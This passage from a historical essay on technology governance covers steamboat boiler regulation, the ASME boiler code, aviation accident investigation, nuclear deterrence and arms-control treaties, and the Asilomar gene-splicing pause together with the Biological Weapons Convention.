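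In 1836 the Institute sent Congress its findings and a draft law that set a minimum thickness for boiler plates and required a test at three times the working pressure. But few people on the rivers read the report, and inventors went on guessing. By 1848 they had patented more than 400 safety devices, and the Commissioner of Patents concluded that none could reliably prevent explosions.

### From fees to salaries

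Congress acted only after the *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati in April 1838 and killed at least 150 people. The act it passed that July failed, and Mashaw (2008), a legal scholar, blames its inspection system. A boat owner asked a federal judge to appoint an inspector, then paid the inspector five dollars to certify the boilers. The law prescribed no test, so the inspector only had to declare the boilers fit for use. Inspectors competed for fees, and an owner could choose the most lenient one along his route.

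The act relied mainly on punishment. It treated any explosion as evidence of negligence and allowed prosecutors to charge careless engineers with manslaughter. Prosecutors brought only 18 cases in ten years and won nine convictions, and the authorities reduced or cancelled six of the nine penalties. Juries did not want to convict a man of manslaughter for simple carelessness.

Congress had also required owners to replace hemp steering ropes with untested iron rods or chains. These made boats so hard to steer that Congress dropped the requirement in 1843. It also required crews to open the safety valve at every stop, which may have caused some explosions.

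The 1852 act gave inspectors fixed salaries and the power to stop a boat from carrying passengers. They tested boilers at one and a half times the working pressure, licensed pilots and engineers, and could arrive without notice. Inspectors in one district could not cancel repairs ordered by those in another. Nine supervising inspectors met every year to revise the rules. They tested paints sold as fire-retardant and found them ineffective, and they banned life preservers made of metal that would rust.

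Inspectors also had to investigate accidents and report the causes. Until then, most counts of the dead had come from newspapers, which exaggerated.

The new service had its own failures. An engineer complained in a letter to Scientific American, published as *The New Steamboat Law*, that the government was already replacing competent supervising inspectors with political appointees who reportedly did not know how to stop a steamboat's engines. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) describes the opposition to a patented safety guard that the Treasury had introduced.

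### Deaths before and after the steamboat acts

The yearly figures in Langlois and colleagues' paper allow a comparison of three periods on the western rivers. They cover only boiler explosions, and the distances include travel by both passengers and crew.

| Period | Explosions | Deaths | Deaths per billion miles travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1831–1838, almost entirely before federal regulation | 63 | 735 | 246 |
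| 1839–1852, mostly under the 1838 act | 151 | 1,557 | 92 |
| 1853–1860, under the 1852 act | 47 | 578 | 28 |

The death rate fell by more than 60% after the 1838 act, but Langlois and colleagues found no sign that the act was responsible. Boats were becoming safer for other reasons, so simply comparing death rates before and after 1838 would overstate the law's effect. Builders machined parts more precisely and replaced brittle cast-iron boiler ends with wrought iron. By 1852, many boats also had separate pumps that kept the boilers full at the dock.

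The 1852 act seems to have saved lives. Langlois and colleagues projected the earlier trend forwards to about 130 explosions between 1853 and 1860, but only 47 happened. The gap was widest at first, with about 22 expected and 5 actual explosions in 1853, and had narrowed to 10 and 6 by 1860. The act therefore appears to have sped up an improvement already under way. The new pumps, which had spread just before the act passed, may explain some of the difference.

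Official figures show a larger effect, with 1,571 deaths on the western rivers in the five years before the act and 315 in the five years after it. The earlier figure came from newspapers, which in the late 1850s reported nearly twice as many deaths as the inspectors did. Even if the earlier figure is halved, deaths fell by about 60% while traffic grew.

These results complicate the best-known history of the subject, John G. Burke's 1966 article "Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power". Burke argued that the unregulated system was failing and that mounting deaths persuaded a reluctant country to replace it. Langlois and colleagues reply that the system was already improving, and suggest that federally funded research may have done more for safety than regulation did. Their statistics do not test this suggestion, and by their own account the Institute's findings did not reach a wide audience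 until 1849.

The response lag was 28 years if counted from 1824, when an explosion in New York Harbor led Congress to consider a law. Congress had the Institute's draft law for the last 16 of those years. France had been enforcing stricter technical rules since 1823.

### An insurer with money at stake

In April 1865 the boilers of the *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi near Memphis. The boat could legally carry 376 people but had more than 2,000 aboard, mostly Union soldiers just released from Confederate prisons. Estimates of the dead range from about 1,100 to 1,800. Design World reports that the heavy load made the boat sway, so the water in the boilers, already too low, washed over overheated metal.

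Inspectors had certified the *Sultana* earlier that month, but a boiler then leaked at Vicksburg. The captain accepted a quick patch and army officers went on loading men, with no inspector there to use the power to refuse.

The steamboat acts did not cover boilers in factories. In 1866 a group of businessmen founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which inspected the boilers it insured. Hartford had to pay for the damage when one of those boilers exploded, whereas the inspectors of 1838 were paid by fee and lost nothing if a boiler they had passed blew up. Suppose one uninspected boiler in 500 explodes each year and each explosion costs the insurer $20,000. The expected cost is $40 per boiler a year, so a yearly inspection that halves the risk is worth up to $20 to the insurer. Hartford also published a magazine, *The Locomotive*, which described explosions and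 their causes.

Insurers can also leave a market. By 1842, marine insurers had stopped covering losses from steamboat boiler explosions, so they had little financial reason to prevent them. After 1852, they became more willing to insure boats that had passed the new inspections.

Insurance was voluntary, so factory owners with the worst boilers could go without it. *Steam*, an 1889 book by the boiler maker Babcock & Wilcox, which had its own designs to sell, listed 170 explosions and 259 deaths in the United States in 1880, and 198 explosions in 1887. Typical boiler pressures also rose from 30 pounds per square inch in 1850 to 80 in 1890, according to *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME).

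### Brockton and the first boiler code

On the morning of 20 March 1905, a boiler exploded at the R. B. Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. The City of Brockton's *The Grover Disaster* (2018) describes how the four-storey building collapsed and burned with workers trapped inside. The disaster killed 58 people. The New England Historical Society reports that the factory had shut down its newer boiler for maintenance and was using an old one.

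The old boiler had a crack in a lap seam, where one curved plate overlapped the next. The overlap kept the shell from being perfectly round, so the metal flexed slightly whenever the pressure changed, and a crack could grow between the plates for years. Farm Collector, a magazine for owners of antique machinery, warns that nobody can see such cracks, and that most pressure tests miss them and can make them worse.

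Better design could solve this problem, though better inspection could not. In a butt joint, the plates meet edge to edge under riveted straps, which keeps the shell round. Massachusetts wrote boiler rules after the disaster. Other states wrote different ones, so a boiler legal in one state might be illegal in another.

ASME began work on a common code in 1911 and published it in 1915 as the 1914 edition. It required butt joints on the long seams of larger boilers and set the highest pressure a shell could carry:

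allowed pressure = (strength of the metal × thickness × joint efficiency) / (radius × 5)

Joint efficiency is the strength of the riveted seam as a fraction of the strength of solid plate. The 5 is a safety margin, so a new boiler should burst only at five times its permitted pressure. With steel that breaks at 55,000 pounds per square inch, half-inch plate, a joint efficiency of 0.8 and a radius of 30 inches, the permitted pressure is about 147 pounds per square inch. Any inspector could check this figure, which was not open to negotiation with the boiler's owner.

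ASME could not enforce its code, but legislatures could adopt it into law. According to ASME, 49 states and every Canadian province have now adopted at least part of it. Adoption was slow. A 2005 bulletin from the National Board, the boiler inspectors' organisation, discussed why South Carolina's new boiler law had taken so long. Engineers have kept revising the code, which grew from 114 small pages to more than 16,000 by 2001.

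The evidence that the ASME code improved safety is weaker than the evidence that the 1852 act did. ASME calls the resulting safety record outstanding, but its history gives no death rates from before and after the code. Many factories also stopped needing steam engines once they could buy electricity, which would have reduced deaths even without a code.

### Learning from air crashes

Civil aviation has the most developed version of this system. Aircraft cross borders as steamboats crossed state lines, so countries needed common rules. In December 1944, 52 of them signed the Chicago Convention. The convention requires each member country to accept another's certificate that an aircraft is fit to fly, provided the certificate meets shared minimum standards. When a foreign aircraft has a serious accident, the country where it happened must investigate and let the aircraft's home country send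 observers.

The convention's rules on investigation, first adopted in 1951, now state that an investigation's only purpose is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. Courts can still decide separately who should pay or go to prison. Pilots and mechanics who expect punishment have a reason to hide their mistakes, and investigators can't warn others about mistakes they never hear about.

Investigators also reproduce failures, much as the Franklin Institute did in its quarry. After two Comet jet airliners broke up in the air in 1954, British engineers put another Comet's cabin in a tank of water. They raised and lowered the pressure to imitate thousands of flights until the metal cracked from fatigue.

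Near misses can provide the same information without any deaths. In 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's. In 1976 the American government opened a confidential reporting system. It had NASA run the system because pilots did not trust the regulator, which could take away their licences. People who collect AI incident reports have since borrowed the idea.

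In 1959, when jet airliners were new, American carriers had roughly 40 fatal jet accidents per million departures, though they made so few jet flights that a single crash changed the rate noticeably. Within about ten years the rate was below two. The International Air Transport Association counted seven fatal accidents worldwide in 2024 on 40.6 million flights, or about 0.17 per million. Part of this improvement came from better engines, radar and navigation rather than from accident investigation.

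The system still fails when the inspector is weak. The American regulator let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification of the 737 MAX. One crashed in October 2018 after flight-control software repeatedly pushed its nose down. The regulator then estimated that, without a fix, the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. A second MAX crashed for much the same reason in March 2019, bringing the total deaths to 346.

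### When failures cannot teach

All of this depends on society being able to survive the failures. Between 1831 and 1860, 261 explosions on the western rivers killed an average of 11 people each, and after every one, boilermakers and legislators could try again.

People also have to notice the failure and trace its cause. A burst boiler is hard to miss, but a harm that appears decades later, or that a company can conceal, may go unrecorded.

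Past failures must also resemble future ones. The ASME code worked because most new boilers were similar to old ones. The first jets were less like the propeller aircraft they replaced, and decades of experience with propeller aircraft had not prepared engineers for the Comet's fatigue cracks.

Finally, engineers need enough failures to study. At the 2024 rate, an industry that made only a thousand flights a year would have a fatal accident once every nearly 6,000 years, on average. If its aircraft were a hundred times more dangerous, it would still have only one every 58 years, so after thirty years without a crash, its engineers would have very little evidence of whether their aircraft were the safer or the more dangerous kind.

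## Deterrence, treaties and the norm against using nuclear weapons

Engineers learned to prevent boiler explosions by examining one disaster after another, but nobody could learn to prevent nuclear war that way. American aircraft dropped nuclear bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. Within twenty years, the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other as a functioning society. Makrehchi does not call this a singularity, because "median life continued" under deterrence and treaties. Deterrence and treaties came after an earlier plan for controlling the bomb.

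### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946, a committee led by the American officials Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed that an international authority own all fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction. According to the Y-12 National Security Complex, the committee doubted that inspection alone could work. A reactor that makes electricity also makes plutonium, so inspectors would have to prove what a government intended to do with a legal plant. If only the authority could run such plants, any national plant would be a violation. The authority would also do its own research because, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's account of the committee's report, a body that only policed others would not know enough to recognise new threats.

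President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations (UN) that June. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Baruch added fixed penalties for violations and a rule that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape them, both of which the committee had deliberately left out. The Soviet Union had few allies at the UN, so without a veto it would have faced penalties set by America's friends.

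The two governments also disagreed about who should give up what first. The United States wanted to keep its bombs until the control system was working, which meant the Soviets would have had to open their mines and stop their own bomb project while the United States was still armed. The Soviet Union wanted a ban first, with existing bombs destroyed within months. The United States would then have disarmed before anyone could check whether the Soviets were building a bomb in secret.

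Inspection was just as hard for the Soviets to accept. According to Time's summary of their position, they objected that it was incompatible with national security. Foreigners searching for uranium plants would also have found military bases and factories, and keeping these secret helped protect the Soviet Union from American bombers.

On 30 December 1946, the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan's main principles by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss 1946, *1946*). The plan could not work without the Soviets, and the Department of Energy's *international control* calls it a dead letter by early 1947.

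Gentler terms might not have saved the Baruch Plan. The Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* presents documents from Stalin's files suggesting that he and his foreign minister did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. Soviet scientists were already working on a bomb, which they tested in August 1949. The United States exploded two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, during the talks.

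### Deterrence and the hotline

Since no authority could take the weapons away, each side relied on the other's fear of retaliation. If a surprise attack destroyed 95% of a country's 1,000 warheads, the attacker would still face 50, each able to destroy the centre of a city, so attacking would make no sense. Both sides therefore put missiles where an enemy could not destroy them all at once, in hardened silos and especially in submarines.

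In the 1960s Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, decided that the United States had to be able to retaliate by killing a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and destroying half of Soviet industry. His analysts calculated that 400 one-megaton warheads would do more than that, and that another 400 would add little because the largest cities would already have been destroyed. The United States had about 31,000 warheads in 1967. Deterrence explains why a country might want some nuclear weapons, but it did not limit how many the United States built.

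Makrehchi lists deterrence among the mechanisms of governance. Unlike every control in the earlier cases, such as the rules factory inspectors enforced, deterrence is a threat that works only while the weapons that cause the danger stay ready for use. It can also make a crisis more dangerous. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, so a leader who receives a warning has only minutes to decide whether to launch before the missiles arrive. The annual survey *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads are on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American.

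The first agreements were meant to make misunderstandings less likely. In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and American officials needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long letter from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. The following June, the two governments agreed to set up the hotline, a direct link between Washington and Moscow that at first used teleprinters. President Johnson used it during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967 to explain that American aircraft heading for a damaged American ship were not joining the fighting. Nobody knows whether the Soviets would otherwise have misread the flight, but sending the message took very little effort.

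### Test bans

Fallout, the radioactive dust from nuclear tests, was the one nuclear harm that resembled industrial harms, because people could measure it. In March 1954 an American test in the Pacific covered the crew of a Japanese fishing boat in fallout, and one of them died. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The response lag was therefore about nine years, although France went on testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. The amount of radioactive carbon in the air of the Northern Hemisphere, which tests had nearly doubled, peaked soon after the ban and then fell.

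The ban was easy to check because a test in the open air releases debris that other countries can collect. Underground tests were hard to distinguish from small earthquakes, and the two sides could not agree on how many inspections to allow, so they left those tests legal. As a result, the treaty "did little to slow the growth of nuclear arsenals" (Woolf 2026, *Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition*).

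A 1996 treaty bans all nuclear explosions, but it has never come into force because several countries that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so. Most countries have still followed it. India and Pakistan held tests in May 1998, but from 1999 to 2025 only North Korea openly tested a nuclear weapon.

The weakness of a treaty that is not in force became clear in February 2026, when American officials accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test in June 2020. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026), the treaty's monitoring network had recorded two very small tremors 12 seconds apart. The network can reliably identify explosions equal to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and both tremors were far below that level. Inspectors could look for evidence at the site, but only once the treaty is in force.

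### Why inspectors can look for uranium and plutonium

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises five nuclear-armed states: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Every other member promises to accept inspection and not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, those members may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and the five must negotiate towards disarmament. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which the UN's members set up in 1957, carries out the inspections.

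The IAEA's work is possible because a bomb needs material that is very hard to make. Uranium ore is not especially rare, although the Acheson-Lilienthal committee hoped to control the bomb largely by controlling the ore. The scarce material is uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium. Power stations mostly use uranium enriched to 3–5%, while weapons typically need about 90%. The IAEA assumes that a first bomb takes about 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Producing that much at weapons grade takes roughly six tonnes of natural uranium and a plant with hundreds or thousands of centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas to separate its lighter atoms. A bomb can also be made from plutonium, and the IAEA assumes 8 kilograms is enough. Plutonium hardly exists in nature, so a government has to make it in a reactor and separate it chemically from intensely radioactive fuel.

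Inspectors can therefore audit a plant's nuclear material. They take the amount the plant had at the last visit, add what came in, subtract what went out and compare the result with what they measure. Cameras and tamper-proof seals help them check that nobody has moved anything between visits.

The accounts are least reliable at large plants. At a plant that separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, a 1% measurement error is 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. Accounts also cover only the places that inspectors know about. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret weapons programme, some of it at sites they had regularly visited. The IAEA responded in 1997 with a stronger, voluntary agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared places and test for traces of uranium and plutonium.

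Detecting a violation does not stop a determined government. In 1992 the IAEA's chemical analysis showed that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The IAEA can report a violation to the Security Council, but any of the five permanent members can still veto a penalty, a problem Baruch had foreseen.

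Inspectors can also lose access. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants, and the IAEA could no longer verify the location of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. The treaty's 2026 review conference collapsed on its last day over differences between the United States and Iran, according to a later issue of the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*. It was the third in a row to end without agreement.

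The treaty's record looks better compared with what people once expected. In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy said that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers. Today there are nine: the five the treaty recognizes, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory.

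Kennedy's figure of 25 nuclear-armed countries was a warning about what might happen if governments did nothing, so the gap between it and today's nine does not measure what the treaty achieved. American alliances also limited the spread of nuclear weapons. West Germany and Japan could rely on American weapons for protection, and the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to end their bomb projects. Inspections probably helped by reassuring countries that their neighbours were not building bombs, which removed one reason to build their own.

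### Counting warheads

The United States and the Soviet Union began limiting their arsenals in 1972. The first agreements capped missile launchers, because satellites could count silos and submarines without the other country's permission. They also restricted missile defences. A country with good defences might hope to strike first and block the weakened retaliation, so its rival would have to build more missiles to maintain deterrence.

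Later treaties limited warheads. One missile can carry several, and satellites can't see them, so inspectors had to look inside. New START, signed in 2010, let each country deploy up to 1,550 strategic warheads, meaning those on long-range missiles and bombers. Inspectors chose a missile, and the host country opened the missile's nose so that they could count the warheads, which stayed under covers to hide their design. Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?* reports that the treaty allowed 18 inspections a year and required the two sides to exchange data twice a year.

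Warhead numbers have fallen far below their peak. The 1986 figure comes from the Federation of American Scientists, a research group, and the others come from Kristensen and Korda.

| Warheads in the world | Estimated number |
|---|---|
| 1986, the peak | about 70,300 |
| January 2026, including retired warheads | 12,187 |
| January 2026, available for military use | 9,745 |
| January 2026, on missiles or with aircraft units | 4,012 |

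Treaties deserve only part of the credit for that 83% fall. Woolf points out that the large cuts came as relations between the two countries improved, and that the treaties codified lower numbers each government had already decided were enough. In 1991 the American and Soviet presidents also withdrew thousands of short-range weapons through matching announcements, with no treaty or inspectors. Verification probably mattered more for keeping the reductions in place, since each side could see that the other was not secretly rebuilding.

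The reductions have nearly stopped. The total number of warheads still falls each year only because Russia and the United States are dismantling warheads they already retired. The number available for use rose by about 130 in 2025, partly because Kristensen and Korda revised their estimate for Russia. China's arsenal grew from about 600 to 620.

New START expired on 5 February 2026 with nothing to replace it. Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Even so, the United States judged "with high confidence" that Russia had made no large-scale move above the limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. Vladimir Putin offered to respect the limits for another year, but Donald Trump preferred to seek a new treaty that would also cover China. Russia then said it would keep to the limits as long as the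 United States did (Isachenkov, 2026, *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits*). Later that month, an American official said he knew of no informal deal.

Both countries could add warheads to existing missiles fairly quickly. In *The Aftermath*, the Federation of American Scientists expects distrust to lead them to plan for the worst. Outsiders will also find it harder to track deployed forces, because the treaty's data exchanges had been the main source of official figures.

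On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Open Magazine's *‘A nuclear war cannot be won’* (2026) notes that they set no target for cuts and no timetable. An analyst quoted in Cole's *Winners and Losers From Trump, Xi and Putin’s Summit* (2026) thought China had avoided committing to three-way arms negotiations, which it considers unfair because its arsenal is much smaller.

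### Taboo, deterrence or prudence

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Deterrence is the obvious explanation for restraint between nuclear powers, but it explains much less of their restraint in wars against countries that had no nuclear weapons. The United States did not use them in Korea, in Vietnam or against Iraq in 1991, and Britain did not use them against Argentina in 1982.

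In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald studied American decisions about whether to use nuclear weapons and argued that a norm against using them had developed. Leaders came to see nuclear weapons as different in kind from other weapons, and their use as something a civilised country does not do. Some of her best evidence comes from people who wanted to be able to use the weapons and so had no reason to invent a norm against it. In 1953, during the Korean War, President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed in a private meeting that the taboo on using atomic weapons would have to be destroyed.

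Her critics reply that leaders may simply have been careful. North Korea and North Vietnam had allies that had nuclear weapons or would soon have them, so using the bomb could have started a larger war. Scientists who advised the Pentagon on Vietnam in 1966 argued, almost entirely on military grounds, that there were few good targets for nuclear weapons there and that using them might invite attacks on crowded American bases. T. V. Paul, another political scientist, prefers to call non-use a "tradition", which governments follow partly because breaking it would damage their reputation and encourage others to do the same.

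The American public does not seem to hold a strong taboo against using nuclear weapons. Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino (2017) asked Americans to imagine a war with Iran in which an invasion would kill 20,000 American soldiers. Nearly 60% approved of instead launching a nuclear strike that would kill two million Iranian civilians. Answering a survey is much easier than giving the order, and Tannenwald's claim is mainly about leaders. But the result suggests that public opinion might not stop a president who wanted to break the norm.

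Iraq in 1991 is the hardest case for the critics, because it had no nuclear ally likely to retaliate. But the United States was also winning easily with ordinary weapons, so the norm faced no serious test. The evidence suggests that leaders' restraint was real but untested, and that both caution and morality reinforced it. With treaties lapsing, Woolf wants governments to rely more on such norms, starting by reissuing their old statements about the danger. The three presidents did so in Shenzhen when they repeated the 1985 statement by Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought."

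Deterrence and the taboo can influence a leader deciding whether to start a nuclear war, but they offer much less protection against a false alarm, a commander who has lost contact with his superiors, or a bomb that falls out of an aircraft.

### Three close calls

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers near Cuba dropped small explosives to signal the Soviet submarine *B-59* to surface. The Americans did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Its crew had been out of contact with Moscow and were suffering from extreme heat. According to Vadim Orlov, a radio intelligence officer on board, the captain thought war might have begun and ordered his men to prepare the torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be aboard, helped calm him, and the submarine surfaced.

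The torpedo and the pursuit are well documented, but the order to prepare the torpedo is not. Orlov told his story publicly about forty years later, and other Soviet submariners doubted it. Speaking in 1997, Arkhipov said the greatest danger came after the submarine surfaced, when American aircraft flew low overhead and fired their guns nearby. He said a captain who dived then might have believed he was under attack. In all the accounts, the men on board had to judge for themselves whether a war had started.

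On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, he did not fully trust the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

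The false alarm is well established, because Petrov's former commander confirmed it in the 1990s. How close it came to causing a war is much less certain. Petrov could not launch anything, and his superiors would have had their own chance to doubt the warning. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, has argued that Soviet commanders would not have fired on a satellite warning alone and would have waited for radar to confirm it. If so, that procedure would probably have prevented a launch even without Petrov's judgement. Still, US-Soviet relations were unusually bad that autumn, and a second fault at the same time could have removed that protection.

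The best-documented of the three is an accident on 24 January 1961, when an American B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and its two hydrogen bombs fell to the ground. Each was about 250 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. As one bomb fell, its parachute opened and it went through most of the steps that normally lead to an explosion. A low-voltage switch still set to "safe" prevented the last of them. In 1969 Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapon safety at Sandia National Laboratories, wrote that this simple switch was all that had prevented a catastrophe, and that a short circuit during the break-up could plausibly have bypassed it. Other engineers answered that the switch was there to prevent an explosion and had done so.

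Engineers could learn from Goldsboro much as they had from burst boilers, since they had wreckage to examine and other accidents to compare it with, but this gave them no practice at stopping a war. The American government has acknowledged 32 serious accidents with nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. Later bombs have switches that open only to a unique coded signal, and parts that fail early in a fire so that the bomb can't go off. The air force stopped flying bombers on routine patrol with nuclear weapons in 1968, after one crashed in Greenland.

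### What was governed

Governments measurably reduced fallout with a rule. They probably also slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, though alliances helped. They have removed more than 80% of the warheads that existed in 1986, which shows that people can reverse a nuclear build-up if they want to. Nuclear weapons are therefore not a control singularity before anyone launches a missile. A large nuclear war would come close to one, because nobody can call back a ballistic missile and the survivors might have no working state left to negotiate an end to the war.

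The case for governance is weaker for the main harm, nuclear war. The response lag cannot be calculated because nobody has measured the yearly risk of war before and after any of these measures. Eighty-one years without nuclear use are consistent with effective deterrence, a strong norm, good luck or some mixture of these. The United States and Russia can each still do what McNamara described, and since February no treaty has limited their arsenals. Nuclear weapons were therefore only partly governed. People limited their spread and number and have so far avoided using them again, but the remaining weapons can still destroy whole societies.

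Makrehchi's claim that "median life continued" is true, but it is much weaker than a claim that the controls worked well. Most people's daily lives would have gone on in the same way whether the controls were working well or badly, until the day the controls failed. In Goldsboro, ordinary life continued on 24 January 1961 apart from the plane crash, and it would have done so whether the switch was very reliable or had held by luck.

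## Early limits on gene splicing, biological weapons and ozone-depleting chemicals

Governments regulated factories, boilers and nuclear weapons only after these had killed people. But in the 1970s, biologists warned about gene splicing and atmospheric chemists warned about ozone-depleting chemicals before anyone had shown that either had done harm.

### The pause on gene splicing

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus called SV40 into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, telephoned Berg to object, and Berg put off the experiment. The worry spread once other researchers found an enzyme that made it easy to join DNA from different species (Fredrickson 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). In 1973 scientists at a conference asked the US National Academy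 of Sciences to look into the risk, and the Academy asked Berg for help.

His committee responded in July 1974 with a public letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), asking scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The committee admitted that its concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, all of them observed the pause.

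About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide whether to end the pause on some gene-splicing experiments that a 1974 letter had called for. On the third evening, a law professor explained how people injured by an experiment could sue, and suggested that the secretary of labor might get the final say over the rules. Fredrickson writes that this made the scientists more determined to settle the rules themselves. The organisers drafted a statement overnight, and only four or five people voted against it the next day. One was James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter.

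*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) ended the pause for most experiments and proposed that precautions should be as strict as the estimated risk required.

| Level | Type of experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Scientists can assess the hazard accurately and expect little | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
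| Low | New combinations unlikely to make a microbe more harmful | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, restricted access |
| Moderate | Could produce a significant cause of disease | Gloves, air pressure kept low so that air flows inwards, weakened microbes |
| High | Could produce a severe one | Airlocks, showers, treatment of waste and exhaust air, tested weakened microbes |

The statement ruled out a few experiments altogether for the time being, including any that copied DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

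The weakened microbes were a second barrier in case the first one failed. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research, issued detailed guidelines in 1976. For some experiments, they required strains of *E. coli* so weak that only one bacterium in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory.

The NIH then relaxed the rules as evidence came in. In 1977 specialists concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to turn into a dangerous gut microbe. The NIH revised the rules generally in December 1978, lowered precautions for many experiments in 1980, and in 1981 exempted work with the standard strain, which about 80% of studies used (Johnson 1982, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*). David Baltimore, one of the Asilomar organisers, helped propose making the whole system voluntary. The NIH's advisory committee voted 17 to 3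 for an alternative that kept it compulsory for institutions with NIH funding.

Scientists had several reasons to comply. The NIH could cut off their funding. Relatively few laboratories could do the work, and a researcher who wanted credit for a result had to publish it, which made a forbidden experiment hard to hide. The pause lasted only seven months and did not affect most biology. Congress was also considering much harsher rules, including a complete halt. None of its bills passed, although several states and towns adopted their own rules. Most companies followed the NIH guidelines voluntarily.

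These rules came before any known injury, so there is no delay between harm and response to measure. But nobody can show that they prevented a disaster, because the experiments turned out to be much safer than feared. Asilomar is good evidence that scientists can pause their work and that regulators can loosen strict rules later. We can't infer much from it about whether scientists would stop if the danger were real and an army or a company badly wanted the results.

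The money in biotechnology would make Asilomar harder to repeat. The South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025) argues that once universities and investors could profit from biotechnology, researchers stopped talking openly about their work because they feared competitors.

Critics also object to who was missing from the conference. Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists, sent a letter asking for the pause to continue until the public had a say. Sydney Brenner, another organiser, recalled that most people read the letter and threw it away (Cobb, 2025, *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*). Wider consultation might have softened the bitter disputes over laboratories that followed in several university towns.

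The most serious omission was weapons. Baltimore told the opening session that gene splicing was "possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare", then said the meeting would not discuss biological warfare. One working group wanted the final statement to call for a treaty against genetically altered weapons, but the organisers left that out.

### A weapons ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which covered such weapons, came into force a month later. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. Countries began signing it in 1972, and 188 now belong to it. President Nixon had already ended the American programme in 1969.

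The Soviet Union instead decided between 1969 and 1971 to build a new weapons programme around genetic engineering, according to Zilinskas (2016), *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*. Soviet biology had fallen behind, and biologists who wanted the new techniques appealed to the military for support. The programme was already under way when five Soviet scientists attended Asilomar, where their spokesman praised the unity of science in a divided world.

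Ken Alibek, a senior official who later defected, estimated that the Soviet biological weapons programme employed about 70,000 people, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia*. That is only his estimate, but another defector had already shown in 1989 that the programme was ten times larger than British and American intelligence believed, the Federation of American Scientists reports. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, finally admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

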